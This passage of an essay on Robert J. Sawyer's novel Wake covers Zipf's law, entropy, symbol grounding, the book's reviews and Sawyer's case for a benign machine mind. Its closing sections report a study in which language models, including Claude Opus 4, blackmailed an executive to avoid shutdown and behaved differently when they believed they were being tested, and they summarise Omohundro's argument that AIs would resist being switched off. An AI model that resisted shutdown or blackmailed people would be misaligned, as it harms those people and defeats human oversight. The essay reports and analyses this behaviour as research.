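| Rank | Count | Logarithm of rank | Logarithm of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 333 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

Between the first word and the second, the logarithm of the rank rises by 0.30 and the logarithm of the count falls by 0.30. Between the first and the third, one rises and the other falls by 0.48. The points lie on a straight line with a slope of minus one because each count is 1,000 divided by the rank, and logarithms turn division into subtraction. Texts in many languages come close to this line. If every item were equally common, the line would be flat.

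Brenda McCowan, Sean Hanser and Laurance Doyle applied the method to animals. Doyle works at the SETI Institute, which searches for intelligent life beyond Earth. The three researchers first had to decide what counted as an item, so they sorted the signals into types with a clustering method that uses sixty points along each signal's contour, according to the SETI Institute's *Animal Communication, Information Theory and SETI*. In *Quantitative tools for comparing animal communication systems* (1999), they reported a slope of about minus 0.95 for adult bottlenose dolphins, close to the figure for human language.

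In the novel, Kuroda and Malcolm conclude that the grid contains information. The slope alone can't show that, because random typing produces a similar line, as Wentian Li demonstrated in 1992. If a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar with equal probability, each extra letter makes any particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of the new length. Counts therefore fall at almost the same rate as ranks rise, and the slope is about minus 1.01.

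Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and Brita Elvevåg replied in 2010 that the resemblance is superficial. They compared random texts with English ones and found that the random texts didn't reproduce the curve of real English. In the monkey's case, all words of the same length are equally likely, so the line descends in steps. This is a good defence of Zipf's law as a fact about language, but it doesn't help Kuroda much, because he would need to make those finer comparisons as well as measure the slope. And because a cellular automaton follows a rule, its patterns could easily differ from noise without any mind behind them.

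There is better evidence for dolphins than the slope. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Lusseau and McCowan (2022) reviewed several other statistical laws of language found in dolphin behaviour. One is that more common words tend to have more meanings. Similarly, dolphins tend to use their more common whistles in more kinds of situation. Testing this requires watching what the dolphins are doing as well as counting their whistles.

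### Entropy, and a score of 16.4

A Zipf plot takes no account of sequence. You could shuffle every word in a book and the plot would stay the same. The second measurement, Shannon entropy, can take sequence into account. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories developed it in the 1940s to work out how much information a telephone line could carry. It measures, in bits, how unpredictable the next symbol is:

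```
H = −Σ p log₂ p
```

Here *p* is the probability of each possible symbol, and Σ means you add up the results for all of them. A fair coin has two outcomes with a probability of ½ each, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten is easier to predict, and its entropy is only 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

The order is the number of symbols you consider together. First-order entropy depends only on how common each symbol is. Second-order entropy is the uncertainty about the next symbol once you know the one before it, and third-order entropy is the uncertainty once you know the previous two. In the sequence ABABAB, the two letters are equally common, so the first-order entropy is 1 bit. The second-order entropy is zero, because each letter tells you what comes next. If entropy keeps falling as the order rises, you can predict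 the next symbol better by looking further back.

McCowan's group used this to compare species. Doyle has put dolphin whistles at around the third or fourth order and human language at around the eighth or ninth, and the novel seems to use the same scale. Malcolm finds second-order entropy in the grid. Caitlin gets third order after she starts practising the alphabet, fourth order after the echoed words, and 16.4 after Project Gutenberg. The synopsis calls this last figure "double the sophistication of human beings", which would put people at 8.2.

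The last score, 16.4, is hard to interpret. An order is a number of symbols, so it should be a whole number. If 16.4 is instead measured in bits, the next symbol is as hard to guess as a random choice from about 86,000, and pure noise would score at least as high as a genius.

Even a genuine score of 17 wouldn't indicate intelligence. A string of ones and zeros could follow a simple rule in which each digit repeats the one sixteen places earlier nine times out of ten. Knowing up to fifteen previous digits wouldn't help you guess the next one, so the entropy would stay at 1 bit through the sixteenth order. It would drop to 0.47 at the seventeenth, which means a trivial copying rule scores higher than Webmind.

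High orders also need enormous amounts of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 280 billion possible sequences of eight symbols. Most will never appear in a sample, and many of the others will appear only once. When a sequence appears only once, whatever follows it looks perfectly predictable, so the entropy falls just because the sample is too small. This affects real comparisons between humans and dolphins, since there are far fewer recorded whistles than printed words.

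Entropy also doesn't measure meaning. *Look who's talking*, an article on the dolphin research, explains that a message's information content in Shannon's sense relates to the number of ones and zeros needed to encode it. Inside Science reports that the method can show how animals' signals are structured, but not yet what they convey.

Caitlin's evidence is that the scores rise after each lesson, which is unlikely with random noise. The string APPLEBALLCATDOGEGGFROG is stronger evidence, because it contains the words she had been studying.

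### Learning from text alone

Caitlin saves the books for last, which implies that a mind must connect some words to things before text is useful to it. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, a term Stevan Harnad introduced in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up one definition after another without learning what any of the words mean.

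John Searle had made a related argument in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The answers are fluent, but the man understands none of them, so Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding.

Rapaport thinks Keller shows otherwise. While she was copying finger spellings without knowing what they were, she was in much the same position as the man in Searle's room, yet she came to understand them. On his account, her brain never had direct access to water, only to signals about it. Understanding the word therefore meant connecting one set of internal signals with another, which a computer could also do. One could object that he has stretched "symbol" to include the feel of cold water, which the man in the room doesn't have. Even if Rapaport is right, Keller could connect words with sensations,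 which a reader with nothing but text can't do.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a practical test of the novel's assumption. They learn mainly from text, with nothing like Caitlin's picture to start them off. In the main stage of training, a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a huge number of passages, and the training process adjusts it to make the right answer more likely. In Shannon's terms, it is learning to reduce its uncertainty about the next symbol, given thousands of earlier ones. Models trained this way can answer questions, write programs and explain jokes, so text is evidently very useful to a learner that starts with nothing else.

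It is less clear whether the models' words mean what ours do. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were fairly close to people's on qualities that don't depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They were less close on how things look, smell or taste, and least close on the bodily actions that go with them. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

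But text does carry some of this sensory knowledge. Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung reported in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) that when they told a text-only model to "see" or "hear" what it was describing, its internal representations became more like those of models trained on images or sounds. Presumably this works because the people who wrote the text could see and hear.

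Keller's knowledge of colour was partly of this kind. She had read and talked about colours so much, she wrote, that she couldn't help attaching meanings to them. But she also drew on her other senses, and understood how scarlet could differ from crimson because she knew that an orange doesn't smell like a grapefruit. A text-only model's training data includes descriptions of both fruits but not their smells.

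## Reception since 2009, and the case for a benign machine mind

Reviewers liked the reading lessons in *Wake*, among other things. A 2009 critic for SF Site, whom Sawyer quotes on his *Review Excerpts* page, had always assumed that a mind born online would understand whatever it found there, and enjoyed watching this one learn how. The journal Foundation called *Wake* the first science fiction novel to show an AI emerging spontaneously and "convincingly without too much plot convenience or hand-waving". That praise is generous, because the packets that never expire wouldn't behave as Sawyer describes. But Foundation was praising his use of "solid, real-world data", and the Zipf plots and Cyc are real.

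Publishers Weekly gave the book a starred review and ranked it among Sawyer's strongest, but thought the "numerous dangling plot threads" pointed unnecessarily to the sequels. Sawyer's page of excerpts leaves out that sentence. It also quotes only praise from The Globe and Mail and SF Site, although the Globe complained of awkward passages and unformed characters, and SF Site found the heroine "too perfect".

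Jonathan Mosen, who is blind, praised the "meticulous" research behind Caitlin. He was then a vice-president of the company that makes JAWS, the screen reader Caitlin uses, so he knew the subject well but wasn't disinterested. Kara.Reviews noticed how Sawyer handles description while Caitlin is blind. She works out that Kuroda is tall from where his voice comes from and heavy from his wheezing, and readers never learn whether he has hair. Opinions differed on how Sawyer portrays her gaining sight. Christian Sauvé, who has known Sawyer since 1995 and braces himself for frustration before each of his novels, admired the scene in *Wake, Robert J. Sawyer*. Rick Gooding, reviewing the trilogy for the journal Canadian Literature in *Posthuman in Waterloo* (2013), thought Sawyer never fully conveyed how disorienting sudden sight would be.

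### Subplots, the heroine and Webmind's voice

The subplots drew the most complaints. The reviewer in Big Other's *Blogging the Hugos* (2010) asked "why on earth" Sawyer had won so many awards, and wrote that the Chinese and ape stories never join Caitlin's. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the flu in the Chinese story leads to the divided Web and that the painting by Hobo, the ape, teaches Webmind what a picture is. The reviewer accepted the point about Hobo but thought his story took a great many pages to achieve one small effect.

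Even the Kara.Reviews reviewer, who gave the novel five stars, wished that something besides theme connected its stories. Simon Litten, reviewing it for the Science Fiction and Fantasy Association of New Zealand, found Caitlin's world "tedious and flat", preferred the side stories, and was sorry when they stopped. The later books address some of these complaints. Big Other's reviewer presumed that the blogger Sinanthropus was dead, but according to the publisher's summary on 49th Shelf, he is alive in *Wonder* and has lost the use of his legs. Gooding found that Sawyer nearly always returns to his dropped threads, usually to good effect.

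Other reviewers shared SF Site's view that Caitlin is too good to be true. Gooding called her so self-assured that she seems to have little growing up left to do. The Sheaf, a student newspaper in Saskatchewan, reviewed *Wonder* and found her "too much at once to be believable". Kara.Reviews defended her as a girl with melt-downs and tantrums, but disliked her habit of explaining things. Gooding attributed this to the kind of book it is, one in which "simple characters discuss big ideas". Sauvé was particularly annoyed that Sawyer explains his jokes, but thought he did so deliberately to reach people who don't normally read science fiction. Big Other suggested, less kindly, that the book is popular because its many references to other science fiction flatter fans by implying that they are the ones who know how the world works.

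The most serious literary criticism concerns Webmind's narration. Gooding pointed out that the newborn mind has full command of language and brings up complex ideas only to say that it doesn't understand them. He thought Sawyer too attached to conventional storytelling to attempt a real solution to this, and he missed the strangeness of *Neuromancer*, a book Sawyer was deliberately moving away from. Sauvé recommended reading these passages in the voice of William Shatner, and doubted that a mind from the Web, surrounded by colloquial English, would talk like an old book. Sawyer's answer is that the mind has read all of Project Gutenberg by the time it talks to Caitlin. Gooding's objection is harder to answer, because even if Webmind is describing its infancy in an adult's vocabulary, the reader never experiences a mind without words.

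### Awards and invitations

*Wake* won the Aurora Award in 2010, and *Watch* and *Wonder* won it in 2011 and 2012. *Wake* was also a finalist for the 2010 Hugo Award, but Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* and China Miéville's *The City & the City* tied for the win.

The book also interested scientists and engineers. Sawyer spoke in May 2009 at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Cognitive Neuroscience. On 27 May, at Google's Waterloo office, he gave a talk that the company broadcast to its other offices. He also joined a discussion there about whether the Web could become sentient. That December, he announced that he would give the keynote at the 2010 Julian Jaynes Conference on Consciousness. *Julian Jaynes news* (2010) lists his subject as "Consciousness in Science Fiction".

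The Machine Intelligence Foundation for Rights and Ethics, a non-profit in Washington state, gave Sawyer's trilogy its 2021 Media Award for the best fictional account of people and machines thriving as cooperative equals. File 770 (2021) quotes the foundation's president, David Miller, who considers conscious machines nearly certain and thinks the future depends on whether people welcome and respect them.

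### Altruism without evolution

In remarks to the Ottawa Citizen, quoted in Gizmodo's *Computers Smarter Than Humans Are Inevitable This Century, Says Sawyer*, Sawyer blamed science fiction writers, himself included, for fifty years of teaching people that computers are "inherently evil". He thought people would inevitably face more intelligent beings this century, and he wanted to find a way for humanity to stay free. He told File 770 that the genre had offered only three outcomes: machines kill us, as in *The Terminator*; enslave us, as in *The Matrix*; or absorb us, like the Borg in *Star Trek*. He meant the trilogy to argue for a fourth, in which both sides win.

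Sawyer explained his reasoning to Philosophy Now in 2010. He said most human nastiness comes from natural selection, which rewarded ancestors who survived and reproduced at the expense of others. A mind that arises spontaneously has no ancestors and no drive to reproduce, so it needn't share our aggression. Sawyer thought it might even be kinder than people can be. Under the biological theory he had in mind, humans help one another only in the hope of some return, whereas a mind without that history "might indeed embody actual altruism". People could then live alongside a superintelligent AI without uploading their minds or merging with machines to keep up.

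The sequels give Webmind reason to turn hostile. In *Watch*, a secret division of the US National Security Agency discovers it and tries to destroy it. In *Wonder*, the Pentagon recruits hackers to try again, and hackers around the world start to disappear, raising suspicion that Webmind is killing them. Webmind, meanwhile, offers help with cancer treatment and international relations. Kuroda adapts his implant so that Sinanthropus can walk again, without knowing that Sinanthropus has a part in China's own plan to eliminate Webmind. The trilogy ends well, and Logos con carne's *Sawyer* (2022) describes its vision as one of world peace, freedom and "humanity at long last growing up". Danaylov (2011), in *The WWW Trilogy*, gave the book full marks but noted that the two sides avoid all-out conflict because of the AI, not because people are wise or peace-loving.

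Caitlin's mother is a game theorist, and her field provides a second reason for hope. Robinson, in *Games, Minds, and Sci-Fi*, contrasts her with another game theorist, the villain of Sawyer's earlier trilogy about Neanderthals. The villain treats life as a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses, and concludes that he should wipe the Neanderthals out. Many real situations are not like that. In the standard example, two players each choose whether to cooperate or attack (A's score comes first):

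| | B cooperates | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they meet only once, each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If they may meet again, each can cooperate until the other attacks, then attack in every later round. Against this strategy, an attacker gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperation is at least as good if the chance of another round is one half or more.

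This argument for cooperation works between equals but not with a superintelligence, because it depends on the victim being able to retaliate. A mind that could disable its opponent with its first attack would have no retaliation to fear. Webmind needs people at first because they run the power stations and routers. If it stopped needing them, their safety would depend on whether it cared about them, and therefore on Sawyer's argument about altruism.

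### Where the argument is weak

Natural selection gave us much of our kindness as well as our aggression. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if *rB* > *C*, where *C* is what the helper loses, *B* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more, the gene can spread, since half of three is more than one. The animal doesn't have to know this or expect anything back, and it may simply care about its sister. "Selfish" genes can therefore produce sincere concern for others, so Sawyer's contrast between human bargaining and machine altruism is too sharp, though he did add "or so the theory goes". Without natural selection, we lose an explanation for love as well as for cruelty, and indifference seems a more natural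 starting point for a mind like Webmind than altruism.

A critic at Worlds Without End raised a related objection, that a self-aware computer would have to jump from the bottom to the top of E. F. Schumacher's ladder of mineral, plant, animal and human. *Wake* gives its mind some intermediate steps, but none of them resembles an animal's life. Sawyer hopes such a mind would be benign because it lacks the animal past that he thinks made us aggressive, but caring for the young also began with animals.

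Webmind may not have escaped natural selection. Its mutant packets outlast ordinary ones, and it has already evolved some protection against hackers, so it has the beginnings of an evolutionary history.

A mind can also have a drive it didn't inherit. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off, and would break into other machines and take resources regardless of anyone's safety. The robot has no hatred of people and no instinct to dominate, so a machine that lacks these isn't necessarily safe.

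Omohundro's argument doesn't rule out a benign Webmind. A mind that wanted people to flourish would also protect itself, but without harming them. Its lack of an evolutionary past doesn't explain why it would have that goal. The novel offers a better explanation in Caitlin's teaching and the books Webmind reads. Kara.Reviews observes that everything the mind learns at first is a human product, including the record of how people have treated one another. But this explanation partly undercuts Sawyer's case, since Webmind would then owe its good character to creatures that did evolve.

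Michel Basilières, reviewing *Wonder* for the National Post in 2011, objected to "Sawyer's Pollyanna faith in the benefits of technology" and thought that some of the book's opinions resembled propaganda. Sawyer had already told Philosophy Now that he was claiming only a possibility: "I don't say we will, but we might". Matthews (2014) offers another defence in *Through a glass, brightly* by treating the AIs and aliens in Sawyer's novels as a mirror in which readers can examine human conduct, a reading that doesn't require Webmind to be a forecast.

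Both defences are reasonable, but Sawyer also said he wanted to provide "a roadmap", which has to include steps people can follow. Danaylov's observation complicates that aim, because if the peace holds because the AI happens to be good, people in the real world can do little to copy it beyond following Caitlin's example and teaching a new mind with care.

### What real models can tell us

Some of the capable AI systems built since then have behaved badly in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues let 16 language models read and send email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Omohundro's chess robot would have had the same reason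 to blackmail him, which was to avoid being shut down.

Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, but did it anyway. In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs in which it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret.

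This is a warning about Caitlin's method, because Webmind learns about right and wrong largely by reading, and some of these models could evidently recognise a harmful act and still commit it. The study is much weaker evidence about Sawyer's claim that an unevolved mind would be free of our drives, because companies deliberately trained these models, largely on the writing of people, who did evolve. Training also somewhat resembles evolution. In Executive Functions' *The God Test*, an interview about Robert Wright's book of that name, Wright calls the training of a language model "a lot like a process of natural selection". The comparison is loose, since a model has no offspring, but in both cases a long series of small changes builds up whatever succeeds. A trained model's behaviour, whether or not it blackmails people, therefore can't prove or refute Sawyer's claim, and his claim offers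 no reassurance about the AI that companies are building.

### Sawyer's later view

Sawyer kept his hopeful reputation for some time. In July 2022, on the podcast AI and You, he discussed a Google engineer's claim that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. The notes to that episode, *108* (2022), describe his stories as exploring how humans and superintelligent AI "can both win". He told Locus in December 2023 that he had backed out of an AI story for the audiobook company Audible in 2020 because *Westworld* and two other television series were already using AI as the enemy. His decision probably reflected a crowded market more than his view of AI itself.

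By January 2025, Sawyer was alarmed by the race towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what human minds do. "Never before has a species willingly created something that could usurp it," he says in *2025 Futurism with Sci‑Fi's Scion* (Kai and Sawyer, 2025), adding that the dinosaurs didn't vote to make way for the mammals. He can see no reason for the race except "the short-term buck", and he distrusts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a company he remembers presenting itself as altruistic and transparent.

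In 2009 Sawyer blamed science fiction for frightening people about computers. Now he complains that his colleagues have warned about self-aware machines for decades and that Altman is going ahead anyway. He was also working on a book called *Cassandra Dreaming*, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. When Kai wonders whether a benevolent AI might govern better than corporate-friendly democracies, Sawyer calls leaving government to a "black box" absurd, because nobody can trace how a neural network reaches its answers. The same objection would apply to Webmind, whose workings nobody in *Watch* fully understands.

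Some of this is compatible with the trilogy, since Webmind is an accident that nobody owns and much of Sawyer's anger in 2025 is at companies that build AI deliberately and for profit. But he no longer talks about the arrival of superior machines as a fact to adapt to, and he shows little of his earlier sympathy for them. He wants AI to take over drudgery, as dishwashers did, and doesn't want novels or films from "a soulless machine". The only rights he mentions are those of an uploaded copy of a human mind, and he thinks such a copy couldn't have the full right to be you while you were still alive.

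Sawyer still hopes for an ending in which both humans and AIs win. From February to May 2026 he was writer in residence at the Hanse-Wissenschaftskolleg, a German institute for advanced study, with a project for a novel called *Domestic Us*. In it, AIs try to domesticate humanity and people fight back. They look for a settlement in which each side tames the other, as he thinks humans and wolves once did. The AIs are whole brain emulations (working copies of brains in software), not language models. Natural selection shaped the brains they copy, so they would presumably begin with the drives that Sawyer left out of Webmind. People would also have to change, whereas in 2010 he had hoped they could meet a superintelligence with their "essential humanity" intact.
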